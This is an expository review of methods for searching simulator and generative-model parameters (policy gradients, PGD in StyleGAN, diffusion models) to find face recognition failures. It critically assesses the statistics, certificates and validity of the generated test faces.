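Nudging parameters one at a time takes more computation as parameters are added, because each one needs two scores per step. Alcorn and colleagues adjusted nine numbers, which took 18 images per step, but 62 parameters would take 124 settings. A policy gradient instead changes all the parameters together at random and checks which changes tend to accompany a higher loss.

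### The policy gradient, step by step

A policy is a probability distribution from which the search draws its next settings. Ruiz and colleagues use a normal distribution with a mean for each parameter, collected in a vector μ, and a fixed variance σ² of 0.05. The search learns only μ. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. Draw K settings θ₁, …, θ_K from the policy.
2. Render a pair of images from each setting and compute the recogniser's loss.
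3. If any loss exceeds the threshold, stop and return that setting with its images.
4. Otherwise, give each setting a reward Rₖ and subtract a baseline β to obtain its advantage, Aₖ = Rₖ − β.
5. Move μ towards the settings with positive advantages and away from those with negative ones.

The direction of the move comes from a short calculation. Let π(θ) be the policy's probability density and J the average reward, ∫ R(θ) π(θ) dθ. Because ∇π = π ∇log π, the slope of J with respect to μ is

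∇J = E[R(θ) ∇log π(θ)].

The only thing to differentiate is the policy, which has a known formula, so the renderer and the recogniser can remain black boxes. For a normal distribution, ∇log π(θ) is (θ − μ)/σ², and the estimate from K draws is

∇J ≈ (1/K) Σ Aₖ (θₖ − μ)/σ².

A constant baseline does not change the estimate on average, because the draws fall evenly on either side of μ, but a good one makes it less noisy.

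Suppose there is one parameter, μ is 0, and the policy draws 0.2 and −0.2. The recogniser gives the first pair a similarity of 0.45 and the second 0.55, so the losses are 0.55 and 0.45. If the reward equals the loss and the baseline is 0.50, the advantages are 0.05 and −0.05, and the slope is

½ × [0.05 × 0.2/0.05 + (−0.05) × (−0.2)/0.05] = 0.2.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the mean moves to 0.02, towards the harder face.

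Ruiz and colleagues define the reward as the negative of the loss and then maximise it. In the example, this would move the mean to −0.02, towards faces that the recogniser matches more easily. But their searches lowered the similarity scores, so the sign error is almost certainly in the text and not in the program. Shu and colleagues correctly use the loss itself as the reward.

### Results with 30 parameters

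Ruiz and colleagues first varied 15 shape and 15 colour coefficients, each within two standard deviations of the mean, and compared a frontal view of each face with a full profile. The recogniser was a version of ResNet50, a 50-layer network, that had scored 99.1% on Labeled Faces in the Wild. It was trained with ArcFace, which pushes the embeddings of different people apart.

For 100 faces drawn uniformly from the allowed ranges, the recogniser matched 99 of the pairs, with an average similarity of 0.518. The search then ran 100 times, with at most 200 iterations per run. Accuracy fell to 36% and the average similarity to 0.263.

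The two accuracies are not directly comparable, because each search run had up to 200 tries to find a failure, while each random face was tested once. The 36% accuracy under search means that 64 of the 100 runs found a failure.

One failure among 100 random faces is a rate of 1%. At that rate, 200 random tries would include at least one failure 87% of the time, which is more often than the search succeeded. But the estimate rests on a single failure, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%, which puts the chance of at least one failure in 200 tries anywhere from 5% to nearly 100%. We therefore cannot tell from this experiment whether the search is better than repeated random sampling.

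### Results with 62 parameters and four networks

In the larger experiment, Ruiz and colleagues varied 60 shape and colour coefficients, along with yaw from −90° to 90° and pitch from −22.5° to 22.5°. They tested four networks, which had all scored between 98.85% and 99.1% on Labeled Faces in the Wild. The networks combined different designs with two training methods, ArcFace and CosFace.

The learned search was compared with three simpler methods: uniform sampling, sampling from a Gaussian distribution, and random optimisation. Random optimisation usually takes a random step from the best setting so far and keeps the new setting if it is better. The table gives verification accuracy, so a lower figure means the method found more failures.

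| Network | Uniform sampling, 1,000 draws | Gaussian sampling, 1,000 draws | Random optimisation, 100 runs | Learned search, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, ResNet50 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 93% | 49% |
| CosFace, ResNet50 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 86% | 57% |
| ArcFace, SE-ResNet50 | 99.8% | 97.7% | 73% | 34% |
| ArcFace, MobileNet | 100% | 99.8% | 96% | 58% |

Uniformly drawn faces were easier here than in the 30-parameter test. The first network's average similarity for them was 0.766, compared with 0.518 in that test. This is probably because the earlier test always used a full profile, whereas only one in nine uniformly drawn yaws is within 10° of profile.

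The learned search found failures in 2.4 to 10.5 times as many runs as random optimisation, depending on the network. If the runs were equally long, this is good evidence that learning from the rewards helps.

Ruiz and colleagues' claim that the search brings the average similarity below the decision threshold holds only for the first network, where the average was 0.282 and the threshold 0.298. The averages for the other three were 0.281 against a threshold of 0.237, 0.305 against 0.292, and 0.372 against 0.294. The search lowered similarity a great deal for all four networks, but many runs stalled before reaching a failure.

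### Is the search better than repeated random tries?

For the first network, the search found 51 failures in 12,587 iterations, a rate of 0.41%. Uniform sampling found one in 1,000, or 0.1%, about a quarter of the search's rate. Ruiz and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that the search is more efficient, but the 95% confidence interval for the uniform rate extends to 0.56%, above the search's rate. Pooling the four networks gives four failures in 4,000 uniform draws, which makes 0.1% more credible, although the networks may have been tested on the same faces.

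A fairer comparison gives both methods the same number of tries. The search took an average of 126 iterations per run. If each uniform draw has a 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one in 126 draws is

1 − 0.999¹²⁶ ≈ 12%,

compared with 51% for the search. The advantage is still large, but much smaller than the fall in accuracy from 99.9% to 49% suggests.

Gaussian sampling is a stronger baseline. It found seven failures in 1,000 draws on the same network, a higher rate per draw than the search's. The next table applies the rates from both kinds of sampling to runs of 200 draws, the maximum length of a search run.

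| Network | Uniform, estimated from 200 draws | Gaussian, estimated from 200 draws | Learned search, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, ResNet50 | 18% | 75% | 51% |
| CosFace, ResNet50 | 18% | 55% | 43% |
| ArcFace, SE-ResNet50 | 33% | 99% | 66% |
| ArcFace, MobileNet | 0% | 33% | 42% |

On three of the four networks, repeated Gaussian draws would be expected to find a failure more often than the search did. These estimates are rough because they rest on 2 to 23 failures per network. The Gaussian faces were also unusually extreme. Ruiz and colleagues set the standard deviation to half the width of each parameter's range, so if the distribution was centred on the middle of the range, about a third of the values would fall outside it. Clipping those values would put them exactly at the limits, and keeping them would produce faces that the search was not allowed to use.

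The number of images tested is also uncertain, because each iteration of the search tests K settings and Ruiz and colleagues do not report K. If K was 10, for example, the search tested about ten times as many faces as there were iterations, and its failure rate per face was closer to 0.04%. The results show that the search can find failures that uniform sampling rarely finds, but not that it needs fewer images than a well-chosen random sampler.

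Tests that used far more queries give better evidence for searching. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, 2026) tested networks on rendered scenes without faces. In one task, a network had to estimate which way each part of a wavy surface was facing, and 25 parameters controlled the waves, texture and light. Among 65,536 random scenes, the largest average error for ordinarily trained networks was about 5.5°. Searches found scenes with errors of about 43°, which random sampling had missed, although each search used 2 million queries, about 30 times as many as the random test.

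### What the failing faces look like

Ruiz and colleagues describe recurring features in the faces the search found: long noses, tucked-in jaws, very pale or very dark skin, and differences between the left and right sides. They identified these by eye and did not count how often each occurred in failing and passing faces, so the effect of any one feature, such as skin colour, on the recogniser is still a hypothesis. Some combinations of these features may also be implausible in human faces.

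For the SE-ResNet50 network, Ruiz and colleagues plotted passing and failing faces by their shape coefficients. Failures were spread widely across the first two components, which roughly control the height and width of the face. On the third and fourth components, failures clustered in some areas, and few had average values on both.

Raising the third component makes part of the head protrude, and raising the fourth pulls the jaw in. The recogniser has to match a frontal image, where these changes are hard to see, with a profile, where they are much clearer. Ruiz and colleagues think this ambiguity explains the failures.

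To check whether average values of the third and fourth components are safe, they propose restricting both components to those values and running many searches. If these found few failures, average values would probably be safe. The plots alone are not enough to show this because the search does not sample all settings equally, so a lack of failures in one area could mean that few runs went there.

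Ambiguity also affects whether an error can be attributed to the recognition model. Nugent and Deng require every scene in their generators to contain enough information for a correct answer, since otherwise the worst case would just be an ambiguous scene. A frontal view can hide differences in shape, so a frontal image and a profile may not contain enough information to tell with confidence whether they show the same person.

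### Where the search gets stuck

In the 62-parameter experiment, between 34% and 58% of runs ended without finding a failure. Ruiz and colleagues report that most of these runs got stuck at a local maximum of the loss, where every small change makes the face easier to recognise although harder faces exist elsewhere. Because the policy's variance is fixed and small, the search rarely samples parameters far enough away to escape.

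These local maxima usually lay at the edge of the permitted range, which is two standard deviations from the mean in the main paper and three in the supplement. A limit can trap the search even if the loss is still rising there, because once the policy's mean reaches the limit, the search can only improve through the other parameters. Ruiz and colleagues found this especially troublesome with many parameters. With 62 parameters, nearly every setting has at least one value close to its limit, and only about 0.15% of the space has all 62 values within the middle 90% of their ranges.

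Nugent and Deng used half of each 2-million-query budget for a method that divides the whole space into boxes and explores the promising ones, and the other half for an evolutionary search called CMA-ES. CMA-ES draws 512 settings at a time from a normal distribution. It moves the distribution towards the settings with the highest errors and, unlike a policy with fixed variance, also changes the distribution's width and direction. When it stops making progress, it can restart from a new place.

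Even with 2 million queries, Nugent and Deng's searches missed serious failures in their hardest task, which had 69 parameters and required networks to pick out the chairs in a room. They took the worst scenes found for each of 25 networks and tried them on the others. For the networks they had trained on difficult scenes, this raised the worst known error by a factor of 2.65. In the 25-parameter task, the same exchange raised it by at most 5%. If a search of 200 iterations over 62 face parameters finds no failures, that is therefore very weak evidence that the recogniser is safe.

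The choice of search method also matters for short runs. Shu and colleagues compared a policy gradient with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to all the results so far and uses it to choose parameter values that could produce a high loss. They varied nine camera and lighting parameters. The table shows the average probability that each network assigned to the correct object.

| Network and method | Start | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
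|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, policy gradient | 64.0% | 65.9% | 18.9% | 2.3% |
| AlexNet, Bayesian optimisation | 60.1% | 43.6% | 30.0% | 25.4% |
| ResNet34, policy gradient | 69.0% | 68.6% | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| ResNet34, Bayesian optimisation | 64.2% | 54.9% | 48.1% | 45.6% |

The policy gradient achieved almost nothing in the first 100 steps but was far ahead after 500. It used batches of 32, so if each step rendered a full batch, it also used many more images. The policy in the face experiments has a different design, but the pattern suggests that some of those runs might have succeeded with more than 200 iterations.

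Shu and colleagues also tested whether a search finds a known weakness. They trained a network without views from high above or far below, then searched all nine settings. For images of cans, the failures formed two large groups, one seen from the top and one from the bottom. Ruiz and colleagues created a similar weakness by removing turned heads from training photographs, but they looked for it by sweeping yaw instead of using their search.

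### From one failure to a region

A user cannot learn from a single failing face which conditions to avoid. Ruiz and colleagues therefore tried to map adversarial regions, which are connected sets of parameter settings that all make the recogniser fail. They suspect that most failures belong to such regions. We should expect small regions wherever similarity changes smoothly with the parameters, because a face that scores 0.25, below the threshold of 0.298, must have close neighbours that also fail. A tester therefore needs to know how far each region extends.

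The method works like the fill tool in a paint program. It starts from a setting where the recogniser fails and lays a grid around it. With n parameters, each point has 2n neighbours, one a step up and one a step down in each parameter. The program puts the starting point's neighbours on a list and tests them one at a time. If the recogniser fails at a point, the program adds that point to the failure region and its unvisited neighbours to the list. If the recogniser succeeds, the program goes no further from that point. The region is complete when the list is empty.

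The result depends on the grid spacing. A coarse grid can miss a narrow band of successes and merge two separate failure regions, or miss a narrow link within one failure region and split it in two.

As with any grid, the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of parameters. In the full 62-parameter face space, even a region two grid points wide in every direction would contain 2⁶² points, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. At 1,000 tests per second, testing them all would take about 146 million years.

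*Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Hamdi and Ghanem, 2019) explored such regions in a simulator's interpretable parameters before Ruiz and colleagues, who believed that they were the first. It varied the direction from which a camera viewed 3D objects. Its method starts from one setting and adjusts the sides of a box around it so that the classifier's average score for the correct object is low inside the box. This avoids testing every grid point, but the calculation uses the score at every corner of the box. With n parameters, a box has 2ⁿ corners, so this method would also be impractical for 62 parameters.

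Hamdi and Ghanem also mapped how a classifier called Inception-v3 performed across the full range of two camera angles. They found pockets of failure surrounded by views that the classifier recognised with great confidence. A sweep with large steps could miss such a pocket.

Ruiz and colleagues demonstrated their fill method with two parameters, the first shape coefficient and the first colour coefficient. Each image pair consisted of a frontal face with a neutral expression and a profile with an open jaw. They also tested a grid of values for both parameters, so that they could plot similarity as a surface and check the failing region found by the fill method against it. The method found the failing region for the ArcFace ResNet50 network. The other three networks had no failing region over these two parameters, although all four were trained on the same photographs.

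MobileNet did best, with similarities far above its threshold throughout. But when all 62 parameters could vary, 42 of 100 searches found a failure for the same network.

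## How does a search inside a GAN look for failures that keep identity?

A search inside a GAN starts from one realistic face and looks for a small change that makes a recogniser misidentify it, while people still see the same person. Unlike a simulator, a GAN redraws the whole face whenever its latent code changes, so the search needs explicit limits on how much the code can change.

Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, set such limits in StyleGAN. They tested three public recognisers: one trained with the ArcFace method, and two FaceNet networks trained on the photo collections CASIA-WebFace and VGGFace2 respectively.

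They tested identification, which means finding a person in a database, rather than face verification. They generated 100,000 faces and enrolled one image of each in the database. They then altered 5,000 of these faces one by one and checked which enrolled face the recogniser ranked as most similar. The recogniser failed if this was someone else's face. An unaltered face would be identical to its enrolled image, so every error came from the alteration.

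### An ellipsoid of allowed changes

Pérez and colleagues moved a code in StyleGAN's W space only along the five directions that Shen and colleagues had found: pose, age, gender, smile and glasses. The altered code is

w′ = w + δ₁v₁ + δ₂v₂ + … + δ₅v₅,

where each vᵢ is a direction of length 1 and δᵢ is the distance moved along it. Each attribute has a limit εᵢ, which is the furthest the code can move if nothing else changes. The limits are 0.5 for pose, 0.5 for age, 0.2 for gender, 0.8 for smile and 0.5 for glasses. These are distances in latent space.

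The search divides each change by its limit and requires that

√( Σ (δᵢ/εᵢ)² ) ≤ 1.

The changes that satisfy this rule fill an ellipsoid, a stretched ball whose half-widths are the five limits. Suppose the search changes pose by 0.3, smile by 0.4 and glasses by 0.25. These are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 of their limits, so the combined size is √(0.36 + 0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.93, which is allowed. If the glasses change rises to 0.4, the combined size becomes √(0.36 + 0.25 + 0.64) ≈ 1.12, which is outside the ellipsoid even though each change is within its own limit.

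Enforcing only the separate limits would let all five attributes reach their extremes at once. Inside the ellipsoid, if all five change by the same fraction of their limits, each can reach only 45% of its limit. The ellipsoid contains about 16% of the combinations that the separate limits would allow.

### Following the slope inside the limits

StyleGAN and the recogniser are both neural networks, so the chain rule gives the slope of the recogniser's loss for each of the five changes. The search, called projected gradient descent or PGD, repeats the step

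δ ← P(δ + α∇L),

where L is a loss that rises as the correct identity becomes less likely, α is the step size, and P moves any point outside the ellipsoid to the nearest point on its surface. Unlike Ruiz and colleagues' black-box search, PGD therefore needs access to the inside of the recogniser.

The nearest point is generally not the one reached by shrinking all five changes equally. Each change becomes

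δᵢ / (1 + λ/εᵢ²),

where λ is the positive number that brings the size to exactly 1. The program finds λ by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. In the example with size 1.12, λ is about 0.034. Pose falls from 0.30 to 0.26 and glasses from 0.40 to 0.35, both by 12%, while smile falls only 5%, from 0.40 to 0.38, because its limit is wider.

Pérez and colleagues ran the search for ten steps from each of ten random starting points in the ellipsoid. The table gives the share of the 5,000 faces that each recogniser still identified correctly when the search could change all five attributes and when it could change only one.

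| Attributes changed | ArcFace | FaceNet (CASIA-WebFace) | FaceNet (VGGFace2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 84.9% | 76.9% | 71.0% |
| Glasses only | 95.6% | 88.7% | 86.2% |
| Age only | 98.9% | 95.9% | 93.8% |
| Pose only | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Smile only | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| Gender only | 100% | 99.3% | 98.7% |

Glasses caused the most failures for all three recognisers. Pérez and colleagues also ranked the attributes by their share of the squared size of the successful five-attribute changes, and glasses came first. They suggest storing photographs of each person with and without glasses, or asking people to take their glasses off.

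Combinations of attributes also matter. ArcFace's failure rates for the five attributes searched separately add up to 6.2%, but it failed on 15.1% of faces when the search could change all five. If the separate searches missed few failures, more than half of the failures in the combined search required changing more than one attribute.

The ranking depends on the limit set for each direction. A change of 0.5 along the glasses direction can make glasses appear or disappear, while gender can change by only 0.2, so a wider limit for gender could move it up the list. Age and glasses are also entangled in W space. Ageing a face often adds glasses, so some failures in the "age only" row may be failures on glasses.

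### More enrolled people, more wrong matches

Accuracy also depends on the size of the database. Pérez and colleagues attacked the same 5,000 faces as they increased the number of people enrolled from 5,000 to 1 million, and accuracy fell from around 85% to around 70%. These are rough figures for the three recognisers together. ArcFace alone still reached 84.9% with 100,000 people enrolled.

Adding people to the database does not change how similar an altered face is to its original, but each added person is another possible wrong match. Face verification compares only one pair of faces, so database size has no such effect there, and the percentages don't apply to it.

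### Looking for the smallest change

PGD searches for any failure within fixed limits. Pérez and colleagues also tried Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. FAB treats the boundary between two identities as locally flat and repeatedly moves towards the nearest point on it, while staying close to the original face.

FAB made every recogniser fail on all 5,000 faces, but nearly always with changes outside the ellipsoid, whose limit is a size of 1. *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2023 version) reports average sizes of 3.17 for ArcFace and 2.68 and 2.44 for the two FaceNets.

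| Recogniser | Failures within the limits, PGD | Failures within the limits, FAB |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 753 | 3 |
| FaceNet (CASIA-WebFace) | 1,154 | 10 |
| FaceNet (VGGFace2) | 1,449 | 13 |

A tester using only FAB would have concluded that ArcFace was 99.9% accurate within the limits. PGD's results prove that FAB usually did not find the smallest change. One reason may be that the ten identities FAB targeted for each face did not include the one easiest to confuse with that face. Targeting all 100,000 would have taken too long. With five iterations per run, raising both the number of starting points and the number of target identities from 1 to 20 cut the average size of the changes FAB found for ArcFace from 22.1 to 2.6. Extra iterations helped little, so Pérez and colleagues suspect that their version of FAB takes poor steps.

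PGD's results also depend on how many steps and starting points the search uses. ArcFace scored 99.2% with one step from one starting point, and 83.0% with 20 steps from each of 20 starting points. Any such figure is an upper limit on the true accuracy within the ellipsoid, because a longer or better search can only lower it. Both methods ranked the three recognisers in the same order, which makes the ranking more credible than the percentages.

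### What a certificate guarantees

A failed search does not prove that there are no failures. Randomised smoothing can provide such a proof, but for a modified recogniser. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an input many times and return the answer that the original classifier gives most often. If the most common answer has a probability of at least p_A and no other answer has a probability above p_B, the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change shorter than

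R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. Cohen and colleagues added the noise to pixels, but Pérez and colleagues added it to the five attribute changes, so each of their noisy samples is a new variant of the face.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the recogniser names the right person for at least 90% of the variants, leaving at most 10% for anyone else. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28,

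R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

This guarantee covers any combination of changes whose ordinary length is below 0.64. The earlier change of 0.3 in pose, 0.4 in smile and 0.25 in glasses has a length of √(0.09 + 0.16 + 0.0625) ≈ 0.56, so the guarantee covers it. A smile change of 0.8 is within the ellipsoid but outside the guarantee. Covering the whole ellipsoid would need a radius of 0.8, which would require the recogniser to be right on about 94.5% of the variants.

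Pérez and colleagues calculated certificates for 500 faces, using 10,000 variants for each estimate of p_A. They tried noise levels from 0.1 to 1 and kept the best result. The average radius was 0.67 for ArcFace and 0.58 and 0.53 for the FaceNets. When they gave the noise the same proportions as the ellipsoid, the average certified region had the volume of a ball of radius 0.56, 0.49 and 0.44 respectively. The ellipsoid has the volume of a ball of radius 0.46, so the average certified region was about as large as the region they wanted to cover, although many faces may have had far smaller ones.

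They describe the certified accuracy within the limits as remarkably low, and make the common mistake of concluding from this that stronger attacks can fool the recognisers. A certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same within its radius, but does not show whether it changes beyond that. Cohen and colleagues point out that methods of this kind may fail to certify an input even when no harmful change exists.

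Even if a perfect recogniser named the right person for all 10,000 variants, the statistical test would establish only that p_A is at least 99.93%, at 99.9% confidence. The radius would then be about 3.2σ, or 0.32 when σ is 0.1, although no change of any size would make this recogniser fail.

The formula is tight in a narrower sense, which may encourage the misreading. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any change longer than R, some classifier with the same probabilities would give a different answer, but it need not be the classifier under test. The evidence of failures within the ellipsoid comes from the faces that PGD found.

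PGD attacked the original recogniser, which uses one image, while the certificate covers a majority vote over thousands of generated variants. The vote can be stable around a face even if the original recogniser fails on some of the variants.

A large certificate does not prove that the answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that an incorrect prediction can have a certificate, and that a classifier that always gives the same answer would have one for every input. For faces, a very large certified radius could be a fault, because the recogniser would keep giving the same name after the changes had turned the face into a different person.

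### Do the limits keep identity?

The weakest part of the argument is the choice of limits. Pérez and colleagues set them by eye, choosing values at which StyleGAN's faces were of high quality and arguably still showed the same person. They did not measure how often other people would agree, and they applied the same five limits to every face. In a random selection of ArcFace's failures, most altered faces seemed to them to keep their identity. The exceptions included children, whose faces change a lot with a small step in age, and faces that already had visible flaws from StyleGAN.

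The flaws are a problem because the test covers StyleGAN and the recogniser together, so errors that StyleGAN causes count against the recogniser. Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute some of the pose failures mostly to StyleGAN.

Wider limits make the results harder to interpret. When Pérez and colleagues raised the allowed size from 1 to 8, ArcFace, which had been the best of the three models within the original limits, fell to 4.1% accuracy, below the FaceNets' 12.6% and 7.3%. But at size 8 the face may well belong to someone else, in which case a lower score could be better.

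In a later paper, *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured human perception. They searched the latent space of StyleGAN3 with a method called BoundStyle, which starts from real photographs and finds a latent code that reproduces each one. It can then move the code up to a maximum distance in any direction, instead of only along the five named ones. The face verification task used a second photograph of the same person for comparison and a threshold that gave a false match rate of 1% on unaltered pairs.

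They also asked 181 people to judge pairs of photographs from both photo collections. The table shows how often the people, and the seven recognisers on average, correctly accepted two images of the same person.

| Maximum change | People | Recognisers, Labeled Faces in the Wild | Recognisers, VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 85% | 99% | 99% |
| 1.0 | 65% | 93% | 81% |
| 1.5 | 57% | 86% | 73% |
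| 2.0 | 48% | 74% | 60% |
| 3.0 | 33% | 46% | 37% |

The recognisers accepted more pairs than people did at every size of change. People missed about 15% of unaltered pairs, because matching photographs of strangers is hard, and even the smallest changes lowered their accuracy by another 20 percentage points. Many of the recognisers' "failures" may therefore be pairs that people would also reject, though the totals don't show whether people and recognisers rejected the same pairs.

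The changes BoundStyle made help to explain the drop. Their main patterns included ageing, lighting and head pose, but also nose shape and face width, which help to identify a person. A cap on distance in latent space therefore can't be assumed to preserve identity without a test on people. This doesn't mean that the five-direction limits are too wide, since the generator, the directions and the scale are all different.

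This also affects training on such faces. Shapira and colleagues trained recognisers to accept faces altered by up to 3.0, a size at which people accepted only a third of the pairs as the same person. With changes of up to 2.0, one network's accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild rose from 70.8% to 84.3%, and it did not fall on unaltered photographs. However, the training may also have taught the network to ignore real differences between people, and they set the 1% false match rate using only unaltered photographs.

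### Searching inside a diffusion model

The same kind of search works in diffusion models. According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of such attacks, the usual method first runs the denoising process in reverse to find a latent code for a photograph. It then computes the gradient of the recogniser's loss through the denoising steps and uses it to adjust the code. Minh-Ha Le and Niklas Carlsson's DiffPrivate (2025) uses this method to hide people's identities from face recognition.

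Shapira and colleagues capped the size of DiffPrivate's changes and compared it with BoundStyle. With the largest changes they allowed, the seven recognisers accepted on average 35% of the pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild and 16% from VGG-Face, while people accepted 47%. Here the recognisers accepted fewer pairs than people did, so more of the failures could be genuine errors.

But some of these errors come from pixel noise that people can't see. When Shapira and colleagues compressed, blurred or similarly filtered the altered images, one recogniser's accuracy rose by up to 31.5 percentage points on DiffPrivate's images, compared with at most 6 on BoundStyle's. Such filters remove fine noise but leave a changed expression or a turned head. DiffPrivate's changes also contained more fine detail than BoundStyle's and were less likely to fool recognisers other than the one they were made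 for. A search through a diffusion model can therefore find ordinary adversarial noise as well as semantic failures. A tester can tell some of these apart by filtering each failing image and running the recogniser again.

The amount of searching mattered even more for DiffPrivate than for PGD in StyleGAN. With the same recogniser and cap, accuracy fell from 98% after 10 steps to 52% after 50 and 42% after 70, then hardly changed. DiffPrivate took about 79 seconds per image, compared with 8 for BoundStyle, so a tester with little computing time could easily stop too early and judge a vulnerable recogniser to be nearly perfect.

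## Are the generated faces valid test cases?

A failure counts against a recogniser only if the images are a fair test. People must accept each image as a picture of a face (validity), and two images labelled as the same person must still show the same person (label preservation). The set must also cover the people and conditions that the recogniser will handle in use.

Meeting one requirement does not guarantee the others. A realistic portrait is valid, but its label is wrong if it shows a different person from the one intended. Even a large set of realistic, correctly labelled portraits cannot be used to measure errors on old people if it contains only young adults.

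### Ordinary settings can make an improbable face

In a simulator, every parameter can have an ordinary value while the combination is very unusual. In their larger experiment, Ruiz and colleagues varied 60 shape and colour coefficients, each within two standard deviations of the mean. If θ₁ to θ₆₀ are the coefficients, measured in standard deviations, the squared distance of a face from the mean face is

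r² = θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θ₆₀².

For faces drawn from the model's own distribution, r² averages 60, with a standard deviation of √120, or about 11. Drawing each coefficient uniformly between −2 and 2 raises its average square from 1 to 4/3, so r² averages 80. About 96% of faces from the model's distribution are closer to the mean than a face with an r² of 80. A face with every coefficient at its limit has an r² of 240, and fewer than one in 10²⁰ faces from the model's distribution would be that far from the mean.

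The Gaussian sampling that seemed to do about as well as the learned search had an even higher average r², at 240 if Ruiz and colleagues kept values beyond the limits and about 124 if they clipped them. Its high failure rate may therefore come partly from implausible faces.

The same limits also exclude most ordinary faces. About 95.4% of values from a standard normal distribution lie between −2 and 2, so the chance that all 60 coefficients do is 0.954⁶⁰, or about 6%. The search could never produce the other 94% of faces from the model's distribution.

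A limit on r² itself would solve both problems. The rule r² ≤ 79 accepts 95% of faces from the model's distribution and rejects about half of the uniform draws. Pérez and colleagues similarly used an ellipsoid to limit combined changes. Failures that a search finds within such a limit are harder to dismiss as improbable combinations.

A low probability under the model doesn't prove that a face is impossible. The normal distribution is an approximation based on a limited number of scans, and some real people have very unusual faces. Only people can judge whether a long nose and a tucked-in jaw still make a believable face, and Ruiz and colleagues' main paper reports no such judgements.

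Learned generators are much better at producing plausible faces. The University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces* describes a study of 664 people in which untrained participants with typical abilities identified only 31% of StyleGAN3's faces as fake. But those faces were ready-made, whereas a search moves latent codes towards whatever makes the recogniser fail, which can include visible flaws. An image that looks real to people can also differ statistically from a photograph.

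### Checking identity with another recogniser

A learned generator can change the person along with the pose, so the tester has to check the labels. The easiest way is to use a second face recogniser, which can compare millions of pairs. The check becomes circular if both recognisers make the same mistakes.

Suppose a generator edits 1,000 faces, and 900 of them still show the original person. The recogniser under test wrongly rejects 90 of those 900, an error rate of 10%. The tester discards every image that a second recogniser rejects. The second recogniser correctly rejects all 100 faces that have changed identity but wrongly rejects 90 of the other 900, so 810 images remain.

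If the second recogniser's mistakes are unrelated to those of the recogniser under test, about 81 of the 810 remaining images are failures, and the measured error rate is still 10%. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, it removes all 90 failures, and the measured error rate is zero. The second recogniser is equally accurate in both cases, so the measured rate depends on whether the two recognisers fail on the same images. This is more likely if both networks learned from the same photographs.

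Human judgement comes from outside this loop, which is why Liang and colleagues had nine people rate each pair. People can also notice a changed nose or jaw that both recognisers ignore. But their answers are imperfect, and participants in Shapira and colleagues' study rejected about 15% of unaltered same-person pairs. A tester should therefore include unaltered pairs in the survey. If people accept 85% of those and 80% of the edited pairs, the edits account for only about 5 of the 20 percentage points of rejections, and the rest reflect the difficulty of the task.

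Having people check only the failures saves money and removes pairs that the recogniser correctly classified as two people, but it misses errors among the successes. If an edit turned a face into someone else and the recogniser still reported a match, the test records a success when it should record a false match. Having people also check a random sample of the successes would show how often this happens.

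A simulator's same-person labels are correct by construction, but people can still judge whether a frontal view and a profile contain enough information for anyone to match them.

### Evidence from digits, clothes and everyday objects

The three studies below measured how often generated test images are invalid, or how much they differ from their originals. None of them tested face recognition, so their percentages don't carry over to faces, but their search methods are similar to those used to test face recognition.

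Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared a GAN, a diffusion model and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses images into latent codes and learns to reconstruct them. They used each generator to search for classifier failures in five tasks: handwritten digits, house numbers, small pictures of animals and vehicles, larger pictures of teddy bears, and larger pictures of pizzas. For each task and generator, they started from 100 latent codes and kept those whose images the classifier labelled correctly. A genetic algorithm then altered and recombined the codes for up to 250 rounds, stopping when the classifier gave a different label.

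Two of the 364 participants looked at each failing image and either chose the class it showed or marked it invalid. Each table cell gives the share of failures that people accepted as valid, then the share that were valid and kept their original label. The figures are for the larger of two step sizes.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 74%, 36% | 70%, 44% | 40%, 14% |
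| House numbers | 39%, 12% | 36%, 18% | 23%, 4% |
| Animals and vehicles | 31%, 10% | 32%, 7% | 62%, 43% |
| Teddy bears | 100%, 64% | 84%, 27% | 94%, 53% |
| Pizzas | 80%, 60% | 87%, 44% | 100%, 86% |

People accepted 687 of the 1,104 failures in the table (62%) as valid, and only 363 of those (33% of all failures) had kept their label. Counting every failure as a classifier error would give about three times as many errors as people confirmed. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because the totals include images on which the two people disagreed, but the valid counts do not.

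The GAN's teddy bears show why the two requirements need separate checks. People accepted 84% of the failing images as pictures of real objects, but they recognised a teddy bear in only about a third of those. Maryam and colleagues asked people to judge the images partly because automatic validators check only whether an image resembles the training data. In face recognition, a convincing portrait of the wrong person would be the equivalent failure, and it would pass such a check.

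Better generators helped, but not in every task. The diffusion model did best by far on pizzas and worst on both kinds of digits. Smaller steps raised the share of sound failures in some tasks and lowered it in others. For faces, validity is probably higher, since a good face generator rarely makes something that isn't a face. Label preservation could be lower, because a pizza can change a lot and still be a pizza, while a slight change to the eyes or jaw can alter a person's identity.

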